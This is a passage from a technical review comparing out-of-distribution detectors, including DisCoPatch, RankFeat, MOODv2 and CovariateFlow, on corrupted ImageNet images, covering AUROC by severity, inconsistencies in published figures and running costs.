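| Viviers and colleagues, 15 types, 64 × 64 pixels | CovariateFlow | nothing | own network | 0.723 | 0.601 |
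| | Diffusion from many noise levels | noisy pixels | diffusion model | 0.629 | 0.758 |
| | VAE | pixels | own network | 0.393 | 0.929 |

In the fifth study, Karmacharya and colleagues tested their sparse-autoencoder detector SAID on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-ES, which varies lighting and camera settings. SAID had a higher average AUROC than seven other detectors on both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, though its lead was smaller on ResNet-50. That average also includes undegraded images, so it cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

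The abstract of the DisCoPatch paper gives an AUROC of 0.955 on ImageNet-C, but the paper's detailed results support 0.972. The paper does not explain the difference, and no average in its tables produces 0.955. The 15 standard corruptions alone average 0.971, and the mildest severity alone averages 0.965. Using fewer patches per image does not produce 0.955 either, since the AUROC is 0.930 with four patches and 0.965 with 16. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

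### Why detectors of new classes can miss corruption

MOODv2 and NNGuide with a RegNet detected clearly unfamiliar images best in Caetano and colleagues' comparison, with average AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.978, but these fell to 0.705 and 0.785 on corrupted photographs. This is probably because a classifier's late features keep little trace of damage that does not change the label, as the layer-by-layer results for SAID suggested.

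With a better classifier, NNGuide detected new classes much more accurately but corrupted photographs hardly any better, which supports this explanation. Its AUROC on photographs of plant species absent from ImageNet was 0.802 with MobileNetV2, which has 3.5 million parameters, and 0.999 with the RegNet, which has 84 million. On corrupted photographs, its AUROC was 0.781 with MobileNetV2 and 0.785 with the RegNet.

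The ResNet-50 comparison shows the same contrast between methods. Gram ranked 18th of 21 on new classes, with an average AUROC of 0.725, but first on ImageNet-C. KNN rose from 16th to third, while OpenMax, which uses the classifier's final outputs, fell from 11th to 19th. The two rankings still have a correlation of about 0.48, so a detector that does well on new classes is somewhat more likely to do well on corruption too.

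Gabetni and colleagues measured how clearly the features of clean and shifted images formed two clusters at each block of ViT-B/16, using 10,000 images of each kind. The separation was clearest in the middle blocks, roughly the third to the seventh. A small classifier trained on features from the sixth block, with labelled examples of corruption, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on ImageNet-C. Most detectors in the study that used ViT-B/16's features or outputs without such examples scored between 0.70 and 0.86.

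The network therefore contains the information, but a detector built without corrupted examples may not pick out the differences that matter. Using more layers is not enough by itself. A Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of only 0.467.

A detector can also learn from unlabelled images collected in the field. S-PUNA, the method proposed by Gabetni and colleagues, starts from 1,000 images known to be clean and an unlabelled pool of 14,000, half of them corrupted. It labels the pool's most and least typical images first, then spreads those labels to their neighbours in feature space. Its AUROC on ImageNet-C was 0.997, but only 0.68 to 0.73 when the pool contained artistic renditions, AI-generated pictures or newly collected photographs instead of corrupted images. S-PUNA could therefore suit an operator who has already collected images from a faulty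 camera, but it offers much less protection against a fault that has not yet occurred.

None of the five studies separates corrupted images the classifier mislabelled from those it labelled correctly, so a low AUROC on ImageNet-C does not necessarily mean that a detector misses the classifier's mistakes.

### How results change with the damage

Caetano and colleagues report results for every combination of corruption and severity. The table shows how AUROC changes from the mildest to the harshest severity for three of their detectors.

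| Corruption | DisCoPatch | RankFeat | MOODv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.998 → 0.998 | 0.878 → 0.987 | 0.632 → 0.933 |
| Defocus blur | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.881 → 0.961 | 0.696 → 0.954 |
| Fog | 0.982 → 0.997 | 0.851 → 0.936 | 0.700 → 0.970 |
| Snow | 0.961 → 0.983 | 0.908 → 0.972 | 0.623 → 0.772 |
| Contrast | 0.953 → 0.969 | 0.832 → 0.974 | 0.596 → 0.864 |
| Pixelation | 0.959 → 0.969 | 0.846 → 0.975 | 0.558 → 0.838 |
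| Brightness | 0.914 → 0.948 | 0.809 → 0.896 | 0.542 → 0.622 |
| JPEG compression | 0.836 → 0.781 | 0.847 → 0.935 | 0.635 → 0.775 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.965 → 0.974 | 0.863 → 0.959 | 0.603 → 0.818 |

DisCoPatch's advantage over RankFeat is mostly on mild damage. It leads by 0.102 on average at severity 1 but by only 0.015 at severity 5, and RankFeat is slightly better on the harshest contrast and pixelation. Averaging over severities can hide large differences in FPR95, since RankFeat misses 55% of images at severity 1 and 21% at severity 5.

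Detectors that use a classifier's features generally do worst on changes in brightness and colour. MOODv2 barely beats chance on mild brightening, and NNGuide with a ResNet-50 averaged 0.533 on changes in colour saturation. Clean photographs already vary widely in brightness and colour, and classifiers have to tolerate that variation.

JPEG compression is the clear exception to DisCoPatch's good results. RankFeat outperforms DisCoPatch at every severity, and DisCoPatch misses 55% of the compressed images on average. Its AUROC also falls as compression gets stronger. The training photographs are already lightly compressed, which could explain a low AUROC but not this decline. Strong compression leaves sharp edges between small blocks of pixels, and the discriminator may treat these edges as the fine detail of a real photograph, though no experiment tests this.

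### How far reconstruction error has been tested

None of the five studies tested an ordinary autoencoder's pixel error on full-size ImageNet-C. They also left out the Mahalanobis hybrid, RaPP, the push-and-pull detector and diffusion on classifier features. ViM is the only detector in the table that measures a reconstruction error on features, and it adds the energy score to that error. None of the three studies that include ViM reports results for the reconstruction error alone, so we don't know how much the error contributes to ViM's results on corrupted photographs.

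Viviers and colleagues came closest to testing a plain autoencoder when they trained a VAE on 64 × 64 photographs. They scored each image by its structural similarity to the reconstruction, plus the VAE's penalty for departing from the prior. The AUROC rose from 0.315 for the mildest corruption to 0.457 for the most severe, staying below 0.5 throughout. The VAE detected noise adequately but failed on blur and colour changes, as the linear calculation and the tests on high-quality photographs would suggest.

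Reconstruction with a diffusion model worked better on the same images. Its AUROC rose from 0.486 at severity 1 to 0.740 at severity 5. It detected noise and blur well but colour changes poorly. Viviers and colleagues suspect that the model restores colours early in the process. On full-size ImageNet-C, Gabetni and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.532 for the same general method. The inpainting detector reached 0.737 in their test, even though the parts of the image it leaves visible are damaged too.

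CovariateFlow avoids reconstruction altogether. It blurs the image slightly to get the coarse content, subtracts this from the original to get the fine detail, and calculates the probability density of the detail given the coarse content. Blur makes the detail unusually probable and noise makes it improbable, so a one-sided test would miss one of them. The score therefore counts deviations in both directions, like the two-sided rule for reconstruction error:

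s(x) = |L(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + |G(x) − μ_G| / σ_G

L is the logarithm of the density, and G measures how much L changes when the pixels change slightly. The averages μ and standard deviations σ come from clean images. For example, an image whose L is two standard deviations above average and whose G is one below gets a score of 3.

On the small ImageNet photographs, L alone had an AUROC of 0.255, G alone 0.618, and the combined score 0.723. Reversing L would have given 0.745, but the reversed detector would accept most noisy images, which L detects very well in its original direction. The combined score is two-sided, so it doesn't require guessing in advance which kind of damage the images will have.

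### Figures that should not be compared

A detector's performance depends heavily on the underlying classifier. Two studies tested ASH on a ResNet-50 and obtained similar AUROCs, 0.847 and 0.839, despite using different sets of corruptions. On ViT-B/16, ASH's AUROC was 0.501. RankFeat scored 0.913 on a ResNetv2-101 and 0.619 on a ResNet-50.

The two results for DisCoPatch are harder to reconcile because both come from its own discriminator. Gabetni and colleagues describe it as a supervised method that needs examples of the shifts, but Caetano and colleagues train it only on clean images and the VAE's imitations of them. Gabetni and colleagues do not discuss the gap of 0.195, which could come partly from differences in training, image size or the number of patches. Until someone reproduces the original test, 0.972 is best treated as one research group's result with its own method.

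File preparation may also have raised DisCoPatch's score. ImageNet-C consists of 224 × 224 crops saved as JPEG files. Caetano and colleagues link to a copy of the clean photographs stored at 256 × 256 pixels, and they resize all images to those dimensions. Enlarging the corrupted files softens their detail slightly, and the discriminator learned to reject images that lack detail. This softening could help explain DisCoPatch's AUROC of 0.914 on the mildest brightening.

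Two results from Gabetni and colleagues also suggest that image preparation affects detection. DisCoPatch had an AUROC of 0.906 on ImageNet-V2, a new collection of ordinary photographs without added damage. In the middle of ViT-B/16, the average features of ImageNet-C were almost as far from those of clean images at severity 1 (a cosine distance of 0.071) as at severity 5 (0.074). Much of that distance may come from something that all the corrupted files share, though it isn't enough for DisCoPatch to detect every file, since it still accepts many compressed images. This could be checked directly by cropping, saving and enlarging undamaged photographs in the same way and counting how many the detector flags.

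The way a study combines corruption types affects AUROC less than FPR95. Caetano and colleagues average the results for separate types, while Gabetni and colleagues pool all types at a given severity. If every type has the same number of images, both procedures give the same AUROC, because they compare the same corrupted images with the same clean ones. They can give different FPR95 values under the opposite convention, which sets the threshold to detect 95% of corrupted images. Pooling then applies one threshold to all types, so a few types that are hard to detect can raise the false-alarm rate for all of them.

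Some published breakdowns also contain apparent errors. For SCALE, a variant of ASH, the DisCoPatch paper gives an average AUROC of 0.887 at severity 1 but only 0.727 at severity 2. From fog onwards, the entries seem to be shifted by one cell, so each severity-1 value belongs to the previous corruption at severity 5. Undoing the shift lowers the severity-1 average to about 0.715, close to that of similar detectors, and hardly changes the overall average of 0.833. In the results for ASH, the fog and frost rows have identical AUROCs, so one is probably a copy of the other.

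### Running cost

Caetano and colleagues timed the detectors on 1,000 images, one at a time, on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

| Detector | Network | Parameters (millions) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoPatch, 64 patches | own discriminator | 6.2 | 1.56 |
| NNGuide | MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 9.40 |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 11.15 |
| RankFeat | ResNetv2-101 | 44.5 | 15.05 |
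| MOODv2 | BEiTv2 | 86.5 | 19.26 |
| NNGuide | RegNet | 83.6 | 31.00 |

DisCoPatch is by far the fastest detector if it runs alone, for example to check a camera. If a ResNet-50 already has to label the image, however, DisCoPatch would add about 1.6 milliseconds and a detector such as ASH would add much less. Nearly all of ASH's 11.15 milliseconds is probably spent running the ResNet-50, since four detectors on that network took between 11.10 and 11.27 milliseconds. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that its feature-shaping step, which is similar to ASH's, takes only microseconds, though on a much more powerful graphics card.

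Training DisCoPatch on ImageNet took about 26 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. Karmacharya and colleagues warn that training the four sparse autoencoders takes substantial computing power. In use, SAID stores 1,000 × 4 × 2,048, or about 8.2 million, numbers as class averages for ViT-B/16. KNN would store almost a billion if it kept the 768 final features of all 1.28 million training photographs.

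CovariateFlow has fewer than a million parameters, but each image requires a forward pass for L and a backward pass for G, which increases memory use and running time. Diffusion reconstruction is likely to be much slower because it needs many passes per image, while an ordinary autoencoder needs only one.
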